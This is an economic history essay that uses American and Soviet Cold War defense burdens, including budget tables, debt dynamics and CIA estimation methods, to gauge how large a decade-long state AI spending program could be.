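# Cold War Defense Burdens as a Ceiling for Long State AI Programs

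## What a defense burden measures

During the Cold War the United States spent about a tenth of its yearly output on defense for most of a decade, and the Soviet Union spent a larger share for much longer. These records bear on whether a state could spend a tenth of its output on artificial intelligence every year for ten years. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a tenth would be about $3 trillion. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, put the whole world's military spending in 2025 slightly lower, at $2,887 billion.

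No government has spent anything near that on AI, so the evidence has to come from the few other programs of comparable size. Pensions and health care cost more than a tenth of output in many rich countries, but that money mostly pays for things households consume. Defense takes workers and materials away from households for the state's own use, as a state AI program would. Defense spending can also be similar in kind to spending on a large AI program, which would go mostly to capital, meaning lasting equipment and buildings such as chips, data centers and power plants. In 1943, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables*, American outlays on military equipment and construction came to 30.3 percent of national output, about four-fifths of all defense spending that year.

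### Peak, sustained and cumulative burdens

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country's borders in a year. Gross national product (GNP), which most Cold War sources use, counts the output that belongs to a country's residents, wherever it is produced. For the large economies discussed here, the two are close enough to compare.

A country's defense burden is its annual military spending as a share of its GDP or GNP. The peak burden is the highest share in any single year. The sustained burden is the average share over a stated number of years, usually ten. The cumulative burden is the sum of the yearly shares, so ten years at 10 percent make 100 percent of one year's GDP. This sum is only a rough measure, because each share refers to a different year's output, but we can use it to compare a short, intense effort with a long, moderate one.

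The Second World War is the obvious example of a short, intense effort. The figures below come from a US government table, *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which draws on Treasury and budget office records. Fiscal years then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Defense, % of GDP | Federal receipts, % of GDP | Deficit, % of GDP | Debt held by the public, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
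| 1941 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 42.3 |
| 1942 | 17.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| 1943 | 37.0 | 13.3 | 30.3 | 70.9 |
| 1944 | 37.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 88.3 |
| 1945 | 37.5 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 106.2 |
| 1946 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 7.2 | 108.6 |
| 1947 | 5.5 | 16.5 | surplus of 1.7 | 96.2 |
| 1948 | 3.5 | 16.2 | surplus of 4.6 | 84.3 |

From 1942 to 1945 the cumulative U.S. defense burden came to about 130 percent of a year's GDP. A program that took 10 percent of GDP for ten years would come to about three-quarters of that. The total therefore has a precedent, but the war years don't show whether a state could sustain such an effort for a decade, because the United States could not have kept paying for the war the same way for long. Congress raised taxes steeply, and federal receipts almost tripled as a share of GDP between 1941 and 1944, but borrowing still covered more than half of all federal spending in the four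 peak years. Debt held by the public rose from 42 to 106 percent of GDP, and six more years at the same pace would have taken it past 200 percent. Instead the war ended, and by 1948 defense spending had fallen to 3.5 percent of GDP.

A ten-year average is good evidence about a ten-year program only when the yearly figures stay fairly close to it. The American sustained burden for fiscal years 1941 to 1950 was about 17 percent of GDP, well above anything the country reached in the Cold War, but defense took more than a tenth of GDP in only five of those years.

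### What can distort the ratio

The defense burden is military spending as a share of GDP, and countries and statistical offices measure both figures differently. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes this share as a rough indicator of the economic load and recommends the data more for following one country over time than for close comparison between countries.

One choice is what to count. SIPRI's definition includes the armed forces, defense ministries, military research, military space activities, soldiers' pensions and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for combat. It excludes civil defense and veterans' benefits. Many governments use other definitions, and SIPRI often has to accept their figures unadjusted. For China, it adds items such as the paramilitary police and research money outside the defense budget, which brings its estimate to about 1.4 times the official figure for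 most recent years. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, so weapons the United States supplied to British and Soviet soldiers under Lend-Lease, its program of supplies to the Allies, would add to the American burden and not to theirs. The historian Tassava notes that the United States exported about $32.5 billion of goods under the program between 1941 and 1945.

Reasonable estimates of the defense burden can differ with accounting conventions, even for one country in the same war. The fiscal-year table lists American defense at 37.8 percent of GDP in 1944. Walker's *Trends in U.S. Military Spending* uses the national accounts, which follow calendar years, and gives 43 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* (2020) also gives more than 40 percent for both 1943 and 1944.

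A defense burden also depends on the prices used to calculate it. A burden at current prices reflects what the government actually paid, while a burden at constant prices revalues weapons and civilian goods at the prices of a base year, usually a peacetime one, and so better reflects the quantity of goods civilians gave up. In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) found that the choice made little difference for the wartime United States or Germany but a large difference for the Soviet Union. Soviet weapons became cheaper and food more expensive during the war, so the burden at current prices fell far below the burden at prewar prices. Soviet prices cause even more difficulty in the Cold War estimates.

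Conscription makes the recorded defense burden smaller than the real one. A government that drafts a man whose civilian work is worth $50,000 a year, and pays him $10,000, records a cost of $10,000, although the economy loses $50,000 of output. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) shows how much pay and weapons prices can distort a comparison. In 1940 the Soviet Union spent 3.3 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent about the same on each. Yet when Harrison valued both countries' munitions at common American prices, Soviet munitions output per soldier was only slightly higher than German, at $1,200 against $1,100. The spending ratios differed much more because Soviet weapons were expensive in rubles and Soviet conscripts were paid little. An AI program would have to hire engineers and buy chips at close to market prices, so its recorded cost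 would probably be closer to its real cost than a conscript army's was.

A defense burden also changes when GDP, its denominator, changes. *How Much Is Too Much*, a chapter by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Japan in 2020. Japan cut its defense spending by 1.2 percent, but its burden rose from 0.99 to 1.02 percent because GDP shrank faster. If an economy instead grows by 3 percent a year and its defense budget only keeps up with inflation, a burden of 10 percent falls to about 7.4 percent in ten years without any cut. Growth also limited the rise in the Treasury's wartime debt ratio. The deficits of 1942 to 1945 add up to about 89 percent of GDP, but the ratio rose by only 64 percentage points because GDP was growing quickly.

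GDP is also an estimate, and statisticians revise it. According to a note in one edition of the US budget's *Historical Tables*, its GDP figures were roughly 2.5 to 4 percent below newly revised ones. A revision of that size lowers a burden of 10 percent to about 9.7 percent. Total federal outlays for 1944 were 45.2 percent of output in the fiscal 1992 edition of *Historical Tables* and 43.6 percent in the later table used above. The uncertainty is greater in wartime, because governments fix prices and ration goods, and bombers have no civilian price. Differences of a point or two between estimates therefore mean little, but a difference of ten points is usually meaningful if the definitions are at least similar.

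Even a perfectly measured defense burden does not show how much harm the spending does. A state program can displace consumption, private investment or other public spending, which economists call crowding out. The amount displaced depends on what the workers and factories would otherwise have been doing. German rearmament in the 1930s began in an economy with many people out of work, and Harrison points out that at first it could use idle resources instead of drawing them from other uses. The Soviet Union was already short of labor by the late 1930s, so its rearmament came largely out of household consumption. Some military spending also benefits civilians. In *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, Rowen (1960) guessed that research, airfields and the training of mechanics and technicians gave back perhaps 15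 percent of the American defense budget, though nobody had estimated the amount carefully.

The defense burden measures only the proportion of a nation's resources that goes to security, not how efficiently its defense departments use them. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, treated these as separate problems, along with the quantity of resources the nation has.

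### Three tests for a sustained burden

A state can reach a high defense burden without being able to sustain it. Three tests help show whether a burden is sustainable, and they apply to each country in the historical record.

*Could the state finance it without rising debt or inflation?* Rowen argued that defense spending put the United States at risk of inflation, not bankruptcy in any ordinary sense. If the government spent more without raising taxes enough, the state and its citizens would bid for the same goods and drive up prices. A state passes this test if its debt is steady or falling relative to GDP and its prices are reasonably stable. Price stability is harder to judge under price controls, which can turn open inflation into shortages and queues.

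*Did growth hold up?* A program that slows the economy shrinks the base it draws on, so the same burden buys less each year. The evidence on this is usually harder to interpret, because many other things affect growth over ten years. In Harrison's figures, American real GDP rose by almost 60 percent between 1940 and 1944, while the defense burden was at its highest ever. But the country had entered the war with idle workers and plants, a source of growth that runs out once they are in use.

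Most high defense burdens end because a government decides to end them, often long before the economy gives way. In 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, judged that the American effort was limited less by the ability to produce than by the decision about how to allocate resources. It estimated that the United States, then spending 6 to 7 percent of GNP on its military, could in an emergency devote more than 50 percent of its resources to military purposes and foreign assistance. *NSC 68* argued for rearmament, so its estimate should be discounted somewhat, but the Second World War had recently shown that a share between 40 and 50 percent was possible.

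By these standards, the American effort of 1942 to 1945 fails on debt and continued choice but does better on growth, helped by the slack in the economy. These failures don't count against it as a way to win a war, but they make it a poor model for a program meant to last ten years. The lower but longer burdens of the Cold War therefore deserve more weight.

### An observed level and a true ceiling

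A defense burden that a country has carried shows that it could carry that much in those conditions, but not that it could have carried no more. In Harrison's comparison, the American wartime burden peaked at 42 percent of national income in 1943 and 1944, while the peaks elsewhere were 55 percent in Britain, 61 in the Soviet Union, 70 in Germany and 76 in Japan. The German and Japanese economies then collapsed under bombing, blockade and invasion as well as the strain of mobilization, so their figures may be higher than any state could sustain. Britain's economy, however, came through without a major breakdown in food or power supplies. The American peak was therefore evidently not the most that any country could carry, and probably not the most that the United States could have carried.

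Writers on defense budgets still tend to confuse what governments chose to spend with what they could have spent. AEI treats history as a guide to a "theoretical ceiling" and suggests that countries should reserve burdens above about 10 percent for the direst circumstances. It notes that the United States has passed 10 percent only four times, each time fairly briefly and for a major war. That description doesn't fit the fiscal-year table well, because defense stood at 10 percent of GDP or more for eight years running, from 1952 to 1959, and the fighting in Korea had stopped by the summer of 1953. AEI's figure is defensible as advice on prudence, but as a limit on what is possible it rests mostly on what governments wanted to spend.

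Rowen had made much the same objection in 1960, when many in Washington thought a burden of 9 percent was already close to the most the economy could bear. Rowen calculated that a defense budget 50 percent larger would still leave more per person for private consumption and investment than Americans had had in 1955. Richer countries have more to spare above basic needs, and Harrison found that income per head was one of the main reasons some economies mobilized successfully and others collapsed. A ceiling measured in one decade may therefore be too low for the same country a generation later, or too high if the country has since taken on large debts or made other promises that voters will not give up.

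Evidence about a true ceiling has to come from states that tried to spend more on defense and could not, or that kept a high burden while their growth slowed and eventually had to cut spending. Such cases are rarer than high burdens, and it is often hard to separate the effect of the spending from the state's other problems.

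## The United States, 1951 to 1964

The longest American period of high defense burden began with the Korean War. In fiscal 1950 defense took 5.0 percent of GDP, and the secretary of defense had promised President Truman a ceiling of $13 billion a year. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by fiscal 1953 the burden had reached 14.2 percent. The fighting stopped in the summer of 1953, but defense spending settled at about a tenth of GDP for the rest of the decade and did not fall back to its prewar share until the late 1970s.

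The figures below are percentages of GDP and come from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, in the 2004 edition of the Economic Report of the President. "Other federal spending" is total outlays minus defense, and it includes interest on the debt.

| Fiscal year | Defense | Other federal spending | Receipts | Surplus or deficit (−) | Debt held by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
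| 1950 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 14.4 | −1.1 | 80.2 |
| 1951 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 66.9 |
| 1952 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | −0.4 | 61.6 |
| 1953 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 18.7 | −1.7 | 58.6 |
| 1954 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 18.5 | −0.3 | 59.5 |
| 1955 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 16.5 | −0.8 | 57.2 |
| 1956 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 0.9 | 52.0 |
| 1957 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 0.8 | 48.6 |
| 1958 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 17.3 | −0.6 | 49.2 |
| 1959 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 16.2 | −2.6 | 47.9 |
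| 1960 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 0.1 | 45.6 |
| 1961 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 17.8 | −0.6 | 45.0 |
| 1962 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 17.6 | −1.3 | 43.7 |
| 1963 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.8 | −0.8 | 42.4 |
| 1964 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 17.6 | −0.9 | 40.0 |

The sustained burden for 1951 to 1960 was 10.8 percent of GDP, and the cumulative burden was 108 percent of a year's GDP. Three years at 13 percent or more raised the ten-year average. The average for 1955 to 1964, when the United States was fighting no major war, was 9.6 percent, which is probably the better measure of the peacetime burden.

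Of the eight years at 10 percent or more, 1956 and 1959 barely reached that level, and the previous year's edition of the table listed 1956 at 9.9 percent. The burden stayed above 8 percent for thirteen years, from 1952 to 1964, and above 7 percent for twenty-one years, from 1951 to 1971.

### The case for a larger effort

Officials who wanted rearmament first had to argue that the economy could support it. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting of NSC 68, described that argument in a 1993 lecture printed with the National Security Council papers. Senior officers were so used to the $13 billion ceiling that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. Nitze privately expected the program to cost about $40 billion a year for four or five years. Secretary of State Dean Acheson kept every budget figure out of NSC 68 because he wanted the government to settle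 the policy before arguing about the cost.

NSC 68 argued that the United States could rearm without lowering anyone's standard of living because its economy had idle capacity. About 4.75 million Americans were unemployed in March 1950, against 1.07 million in 1943, and industrial production had fallen by about a quarter since 1944. The paper expected GNP to rise soon from about $255 billion to $300 billion, and argued that the government could take part of that increase for defense. It cited the Second World War, when personal consumption rose by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944, after adjusting for prices, even as the government's use of resources grew sharply.

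Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, agreed with Nitze that the country could sustain $40 billion a year in defense spending if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. Keyserling would have preferred to spend the money on civilian programs, so he was assessing what the economy could support more than arguing for arms.

Forty billion dollars was about 16 percent of GNP in 1949 and 13 percent of the $300 billion GNP that the drafters expected. NSC 68 does not set the 20 percent target that historians often attribute to them. The first estimate of the program's cost, made in September 1950, did come close to that figure. It projected that total national security spending would rise to $63.4 billion by 1953, which was 21 percent of $300 billion. Because prices and output then rose faster than expected, the same sum would have been about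 17 percent of GDP in fiscal 1953. The actual peak of 14.2 percent was therefore near the level that Nitze and Keyserling had discussed and well below the most ambitious plan.

In December 1950, after China had entered the war, Keyserling's staff made the economic case for a military build-up in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economics of National Defense* (1950). The council argued that economists should not object to a build-up merely because it was a burden, but only if its size or speed was clearly beyond the country's industrial power or threatened to destroy that power. The council judged that the existing effort, at about 7 percent of output, was nowhere near that point.

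The council was more cautious than NSC 68 about idle capacity. It thought the economy was close to full use of its workers and plant by mid-1950, with much less slack than in 1939. It expected growth to come instead from longer hours, a larger labor force and better technology, and predicted that total output could rise by about 25 percent in five years. Current national accounts show real growth of almost exactly 25 percent between 1950 and 1955.

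### Taxes and controls

The council wanted the government to pay for defense out of current taxes. It based this on what economists of the time called the inflationary gap. If an economy produces $100 of goods and the government buys $14 of them as weapons, the people who made the weapons still earn wages and profits, so there is $100 of income but only $86 of goods for civilians to buy. Unless the government taxes away the difference or persuades people to save it, they bid up prices. Producing more does not close the gap by itself, because extra production also creates extra income.

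The council thought borrowing could be appropriate in a short, intense effort but was dangerous in a long one, because people who buy bonds today may want to sell them and spend the money a few years later, while the defense program is still running. The council also rejected the idea that borrowing would spare the public a burden by moving it to later years. It argued that the country had to give up the men in uniform and the steel in tanks at once, however the Treasury raised the money. The council was right about the resources, but borrowing also changes which citizens pay and, if it reduces private investment, leaves later taxpayers with a smaller economy.

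Truman warned Congress in the January 1951 *Economic Report* that the new burdens on the economy would be "of long duration". Congress had already begun to raise taxes. Three laws between September 1950 and October 1951 raised the top corporate rate from 38 to 52 percent and the lowest personal rate from about 17 to 22 percent. They also brought back a wartime tax on excess profits. Federal receipts rose from 14.4 percent of GDP in 1950 to 19.0 percent in 1952.

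Higher taxes covered only about half of the increase in the defense burden between 1950 and 1953. The burden rose by 9.2 points of GDP, while federal receipts rose by 4.3 points. Other federal spending fell by 4.4 points, partly because veterans' benefits and Marshall Plan aid to Europe were already declining, and the deficit widened by 0.6 points. A government that began with fewer temporary programs to wind down would have had to raise taxes further or borrow more.

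The budget record doesn't support Nitze's recollection in old age that heavy deficit spending caused the persistent inflation that followed. The 1951 surplus offset most of the deficits of the next three years, leaving a net deficit of about half a percent of GDP for the four years together.

The government also imposed a general freeze on prices and wages in January 1951 and rationed steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers. The council had warned that such controls could not replace taxes, because a price ceiling leaves buyers with as much money to spend. It also preferred letting a few prices rise to losing production that the country needed.

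Most of the inflation came before the controls and before most of the spending. The council noted that prices and credit rose sharply after the invasion, before defense orders had increased. Consumers and businesses were buying ahead because they remembered the shortages of World War II. Rowen estimated that prices rose about 10 percent between mid-1950 and mid-1952 and attributed the rise largely to this buying. By 1952 consumer prices were rising at about 2 percent a year, and inflation stayed low after President Eisenhower removed the controls in early 1953. This suggests that by then taxes were restraining demand more than controls were.

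After the war Congress let the excess profits tax and some of the other increases expire. From 1955 to 1964 federal receipts stayed between 16.2 and 17.8 percent of GDP, and the defense burden ranged from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. Defense could take so much of these modest receipts because the federal government spent comparatively little on anything else. In 1954 nondefense spending, including interest, was 5.7 percent of GDP.

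### Why the debt ratio fell

Debt held by the public fell from 80.2 percent of GDP in 1950 to 45.6 percent in 1960 because GDP grew faster than the debt. The government ran deficits in six of the ten years, and the debt rose from about $219 billion to $237 billion. Over the same period, GDP in current dollars grew by about 90 percent, as real output rose by about 49 percent and prices by about 28 percent.

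If the debt had stayed at $219 billion, the ratio would have dropped by 38 points. If that drop is divided in proportion to the two growth rates, real growth accounts for about 24 points and inflation for 14. New borrowing added back a little over 3 points. More than a third of the ten-year fall came in fiscal 1951, when a surplus, a boom and the burst of panic buying coincided. Part of the fall came at the expense of people who had bought war bonds in the 1940s, because inflation reduced what their savings could buy.

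Low interest rates also helped, but their effect is harder to see because interest is already part of federal spending. It becomes visible if we separate interest from the rest of the budget:

*new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + i) / (1 + g) − primary surplus*

Here *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP in dollars, and the primary surplus is receipts minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. When *g* exceeds *i*, the ratio of debt to GDP falls even if the primary surplus is zero.

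In the 1950s *g* averaged about 6.6 percent a year. The average interest rate on the debt was about 2.2 percent in 1950 and 3.3 percent in 1960, because much of the debt dated from the years when the Federal Reserve had held down the government's borrowing costs. With an average rate of about 2.6 percent, the formula implies a primary surplus of roughly 1 percent of GDP a year. If the government had paid 5 percent instead, with the same taxes and programs, the debt ratio in 1960 would have been about 59 percent, or about 13 points higher than it was. These 13 points can't be added to those from growth and inflation, because they are another way of accounting for the same fall in the debt ratio.

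Even at 5 percent interest, the ratio would have been well below its 1950 level. The American effort comfortably passes the financing test, but under favorable conditions. A state with the same initial debt but higher interest rates and slower growth would need larger primary surpluses to get the same result.

### What civilians gave up

Rowen used the Korean War to argue that rearmament had required very little sacrifice from civilians. Between mid-1950 and mid-1952, defense spending roughly tripled and total government spending rose from $40 billion to $80 billion a year. Over the same two years, consumer spending rose from about $190 billion to $210 billion and business investment in plant and equipment from $46 billion to $49 billion, but both were about constant after adjusting for inflation. The extra resources came from longer hours, lower unemployment and higher productivity, and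 Rowen concluded that Americans had given up mainly leisure for the war.

The national accounts are less reassuring when measured as shares of output. GNP can be divided into military purchases, all other purchases by federal, state and local government, and private purchases, which cover consumption, investment and net exports. The military share rose from 5.0 percent in 1950 to 13.2 percent in 1953. Over the same period, the private share fell from 86.5 to 77.7 percent, while the civilian government share rose slightly. The private share recovered to 81.5 percent by 1955, but that was still 5 percentage points below its 1950 level, which it never regained during the Cold War.

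The same pattern holds over the longer period 1948 to 1989. A regression of yearly changes in the private share on yearly changes in the military share gives a slope of −1.004, with a standard error of 0.077. On average, a one-point rise in the military share accompanied a fall of about one point in the private share. Changes in the military share explain almost none of the changes in the civilian government share.

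This result is partly arithmetic because the three shares always add up to 100. If the civilian government share does not move with military spending, the private share must offset the whole change. The informative finding is that the civilian government share did not move with military spending. This is consistent with the fall in other federal spending during the Korean War because the two measures cover different things. Federal outlays include veterans' benefits and interest, which are payments to people, not purchases of goods, while the national accounts also count the schools and roads that states and cities were buying.

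Rowen's figures and these shares are compatible. Private buyers bought about as much in 1952 as in 1950, so they got almost none of the growth. Whether that was a sacrifice depends on what would have happened without the war. If the economy would have grown nearly as fast anyway, civilians lost two years of rising living standards, but they lost less if defense orders brought idle workers and machines into use. The council's remark that the economy was already near full employment in mid-1950 suggests the larger loss. The council had also told wage earners to expect no gains for two or three years.

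Some economists have questioned whether defense should count as output at all. Simon Kuznets, who led the development of the original American national accounts, favored a peacetime measure that treated defense as a cost of keeping the economy safe. Subtracting defense from real GNP makes little difference to growth over the long run. From 1948 to 1989, GNP excluding defense grew by 3.21 percent a year, against 3.10 percent for total GNP. The difference is large in the early 1950s, however. Total GNP boomed through 1953 and then shrank by 1.3 percent in 1954, as the government cut its orders. GNP excluding defense barely grew in 1952, when private purchases fell, and rose by 1.0 percent in the recession year of 1954. GNP growth during a rapid build-up is therefore a poor measure of how well civilians are doing.

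### Eisenhower's long haul

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 believing Truman's defense program was too expensive to keep up. Truman's planners had treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger, when they expected the Soviet Union to have enough atomic bombs to deter an American nuclear attack. Eisenhower saw no reason to expect a crisis in any particular year. He thought the contest might last for decades and the country needed a level of defense it could sustain over what he called the "long haul".

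NSC 162/2, the security policy that Eisenhower approved in October 1953, defined security to include economic health. The government had to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy or its institutions. Eisenhower and the Treasury feared that permanently high taxes would discourage work and investment, that deficits would cause inflation, and that inflation would bring back controls. The administration's answer, the New Look, relied more on nuclear weapons and bombers, which cost less than large armies. The defense burden fell from 14.2 percent of GDP in 1953 to 10.0 percent in 1956.

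Eisenhower and Keyserling disagreed mainly about how far ahead to look. Both accepted that the United States could produce more arms. Keyserling's council had looked about five years ahead and expected economic growth to make room for the program. Eisenhower worried about the slower damage that high taxes and a large state might do over a generation, and about whether voters would accept them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, a committee of outside experts recommended another large build-up. Eisenhower resisted because he feared that the public would refuse to pay for it. At one meeting he remarked wryly that whatever sums the government authorized soon turned into actual spending.

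Nobody can show that Eisenhower's caution was necessary. The United States never tried to sustain a defense burden of 14 percent for ten years, so the effects on incentives and politics are unknown. In the 1950s, a burden of about 10 percent was compatible with stable prices and a falling debt ratio, a better outcome than the most worried budget-cutters of the time expected.

### Rowen's answer in 1960

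Rowen's study for Congress, from the end of Eisenhower's second term, addressed the question directly in a section headed "How much defense can we stand". Rowen wanted stronger forces and used the study partly to argue for them, but he was careful about how an increase would work.

The speed of the increase mattered most for inflation. In 1960 the defense budget was a little over $40 billion. Rowen expected almost no trouble from a $10 billion increase spread over several years, because economic growth would add $10 billion to annual revenue within three or four years. If the budget rose by that much at once, the government would need additional taxes until growth caught up. It might even have to collect somewhat more than it spent, since raising taxes and spending by the same amount can still raise total demand. For an increase of about $20 billion, Rowen cited a 1957 study which found that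 returning to 1952 tax rates would probably have prevented serious inflation.

Rowen found little evidence that taxes on this scale would discourage effort. Americans seemed to have worked as willingly during the Korean War as in the 1920s or the late 1950s. Rowen was less sure about business, where high taxes might encourage waste, and acknowledged that large, sustained tax increases might do some harm. Sustained increases matter most for a ten-year program, but Rowen had little evidence about them beyond the three years of Korean War taxes.

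Rowen thought the net effect of defense spending on growth was also still quite uncertain. Military research helped civilian industry, and a large, steady budget softened recessions. But the government had taken much of industry out of ordinary competition, and Rowen suspected that defense firms were grossly inefficient. Sudden changes in the budget could also do damage, as when the 1953 cuts deepened the recession that followed.

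The study ends with four possible budgets for the 1960s. One is Rowen's figure of $60 billion for a constant 9 percent share of GNP. It implies a GNP of about $670 billion in 1970, which we can use to express the other three budgets as shares too.

| Path | Defense budget in 1970 | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: cut to 6 percent of GNP | about $40 billion | 6 percent |
| Constant share | about $60 billion | 9 percent |
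| Growth of 7 percent a year, to keep up with the Communist countries | about $80 billion | 12 percent |
| Crisis, such as a major defeat abroad | $100 billion or more | 15 percent or more |

Rowen believed that the United States could probably manage the 12 percent path without raising taxes, by using the revenue from economic growth. This would have worked only if defense took nearly all of that revenue. Federal receipts were about 18 percent of GDP, so growth of some $190 billion in GNP would have yielded about $34 billion a year, or somewhat more as rising incomes moved people into higher tax brackets. The defense budget on this path would have grown by about $40 billion, leaving nothing for the many new civilian programs that voters and politicians wanted in the 1960s.

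### How the burden came down

Between fiscal 1953 and 1956, the defense burden fell from 14.2 to 10.0 percent. The government cut defense outlays from $52.8 billion to $42.5 billion, a drop of more than a fifth after inflation, while the economy grew by about 10 percent. The cuts account for roughly three-quarters of the fall in the burden, and growth for the rest.

After 1956 the burden fell because the economy grew faster than the defense budget. Defense outlays rose to $48.1 billion by 1960 and $54.8 billion in 1964, after President Kennedy expanded both nuclear and conventional forces. Adjusted for general inflation, the 1964 budget was about a tenth larger than the 1956 budget. Real GDP grew by about 30 percent over the same period, so the burden fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. From 1960 to 1964 alone, the real budget rose by about 8 percent and the economy by about 18 percent.

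A real cut came only in fiscal 1965, when outlays fell to $50.6 billion and the burden to 7.4 percent. The Vietnam War then pushed the burden back up to 9.4 percent in 1968. It fell to 4.6 percent by 1979, rose to 6.2 percent in 1986 during the Carter and Reagan build-up, and fell to 3.0 percent by 1999.

Eisenhower cut defense out of concern for the future, and later governments let it shrink relative to an economy that was growing well. No cut in this record was made because the government could no longer borrow or because output was collapsing. Meanwhile, federal spending outside defense rose from 6.2 percent of GDP in 1953 to 10.0 percent in 1964 and 15.5 percent in 1979, much of it in pensions, health care and other benefits that are hard to withdraw. Private purchases stayed close to 80 percent of GNP from 1951 to 1989, and civilian government took up nearly all of the share that defense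 gave up.

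## How large the Soviet defense burden was

The Soviet government published a defense budget every year, but for much of the Cold War the figure was false. Throughout the 1970s it stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles. The 1980 figure was 17.1 billion, or 2.8 percent of GNP, which was less than Soviet households spent on sweets and sugar, according to an article from the Hoover Institution. Outside observers did not believe that this sum paid for forces comparable to those of the United States. Western estimates of the real share in 1980 ranged from about 8 to 17 percent, and some writers put it higher.

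### Why the budget was no guide

*How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) describes the published Soviet defense budgets of the 1920s and 1930s as mostly truthful, except between 1931 and 1935, when Stalin's government understated them to influence disarmament talks in Geneva. They were fairly truthful again after the war and into the 1950s. By 1960 the published figure was 9.3 billion rubles, but two former Soviet officials put the true figure at 15.3 billion. The motive was much the same as in 1931, because Moscow kept proposing mutual cuts in military budgets and a low figure made its proposals look more sincere.

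The published figure covered mainly the running costs of the armed forces. Officials put weapons purchases and military research under the budget heading for the national economy, along with civilian investment and subsidies. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the full total, and that even most members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, did not.

Even honest accounts would have been hard to interpret, because the government set prices and subsidized arms factories and their suppliers. Dmitri Steinberg, a scholar who tried to reconstruct the hidden accounts, put these subsidies at 44.7 billion rubles in 1988, when the military paid 34.2 billion for its weapons. By his estimate, each ruble the military spent on weapons bought goods that cost about 2.3 rubles to make. Conscripts were also cheap, paid 7 rubles a month according to a Soviet spokesman quoted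 in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion*.

### Counting forces and pricing them

The CIA estimated Soviet defense spending from the forces themselves instead of the official budget. It called this method "building blocks" or "direct costing". Its analysts used intelligence to estimate how many missiles, aircraft, ships and soldiers the Soviet Union had or acquired each year. They multiplied each quantity by a price from a fixed base year and added up the results. They used the Soviet price when they knew it. Otherwise they estimated what the item would have cost in the United States and converted the dollars into rubles, using a ratio for that type of goods.

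The CIA calculated the defense burden by dividing its estimate of total defense spending by Soviet GNP, which it also had to estimate because official output statistics were too sparse and flawed to use directly. According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the agency built its own national accounts from statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers, and adjusted Soviet prices to bring them closer to real production costs.

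In an invented example, a country has 2 million conscripts, who cost 1,000 rubles each per year, and buys 5,000 tanks at 200,000 rubles each and 100 missiles at 20 million rubles each. It spends 2 billion rubles on conscripts, 1 billion on tanks and 2 billion on missiles, for a total of 5 billion. If its GNP is 50 billion rubles, its defense burden is 10 percent.

| Change to the estimate | Defense cost, billions | GNP, billions | Burden, % |
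|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 rubles | 50 rubles | 10.0 |
| Analysts find 1,000 more tanks | 5.2 rubles | 50 rubles | 10.4 |
| Missiles turn out to cost twice as much | 7.0 rubles | 50 rubles | 14.0 |
| GNP turns out to be a fifth smaller | 5.0 rubles | 40 rubles | 12.5 |
| Analysts value everything in dollars | 24 dollars | 200 dollars | 12.0 |

The force is larger only in the case with extra tanks. The dollar calculation assumes that a tank costs $400,000, a missile $20 million and a soldier $10,000 a year, so soldiers make up most of the cost. A conscript army looks more expensive at American wages than at the wages it actually pays. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense*, written when the agency's estimates were still low, put the Soviet burden at about 8 percent of GNP in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices.

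### Why the CIA's estimate kept rising

The CIA's estimate of the Soviet defense burden roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Most of the increase came from new information about costs, and very little from growth in the burden itself. This is easiest to see by comparing estimates the agency made at different dates for the same years.

| Date of estimate | Prices used | Years described | Defense, % of GNP |
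|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1970 rubles | early 1970s | under 8 |
| 1976 | 1970 rubles | 1970–75 | 11–13 |
| 1978 | 1970 rubles | 1967–77 | 11–13 |
| 1985 | 1970 rubles | 1965–84 | 13–14 |
| 1985 | current rubles | early 1980s | 14–16 |
| Final series | 1982 rubles | 1960–90 | 14–16 |

The largest revision came in May 1976, when the CIA raised its year-old estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975 from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion. This was an increase of between 60 and 75 percent, though writers often call it a doubling. The gap is wider for older estimates. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) gave 20.4 billion rubles for that year's military and space spending. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* (1978) gave 35 to 40 billion for the same year, although some of the difference may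 reflect the use of 1970 prices.

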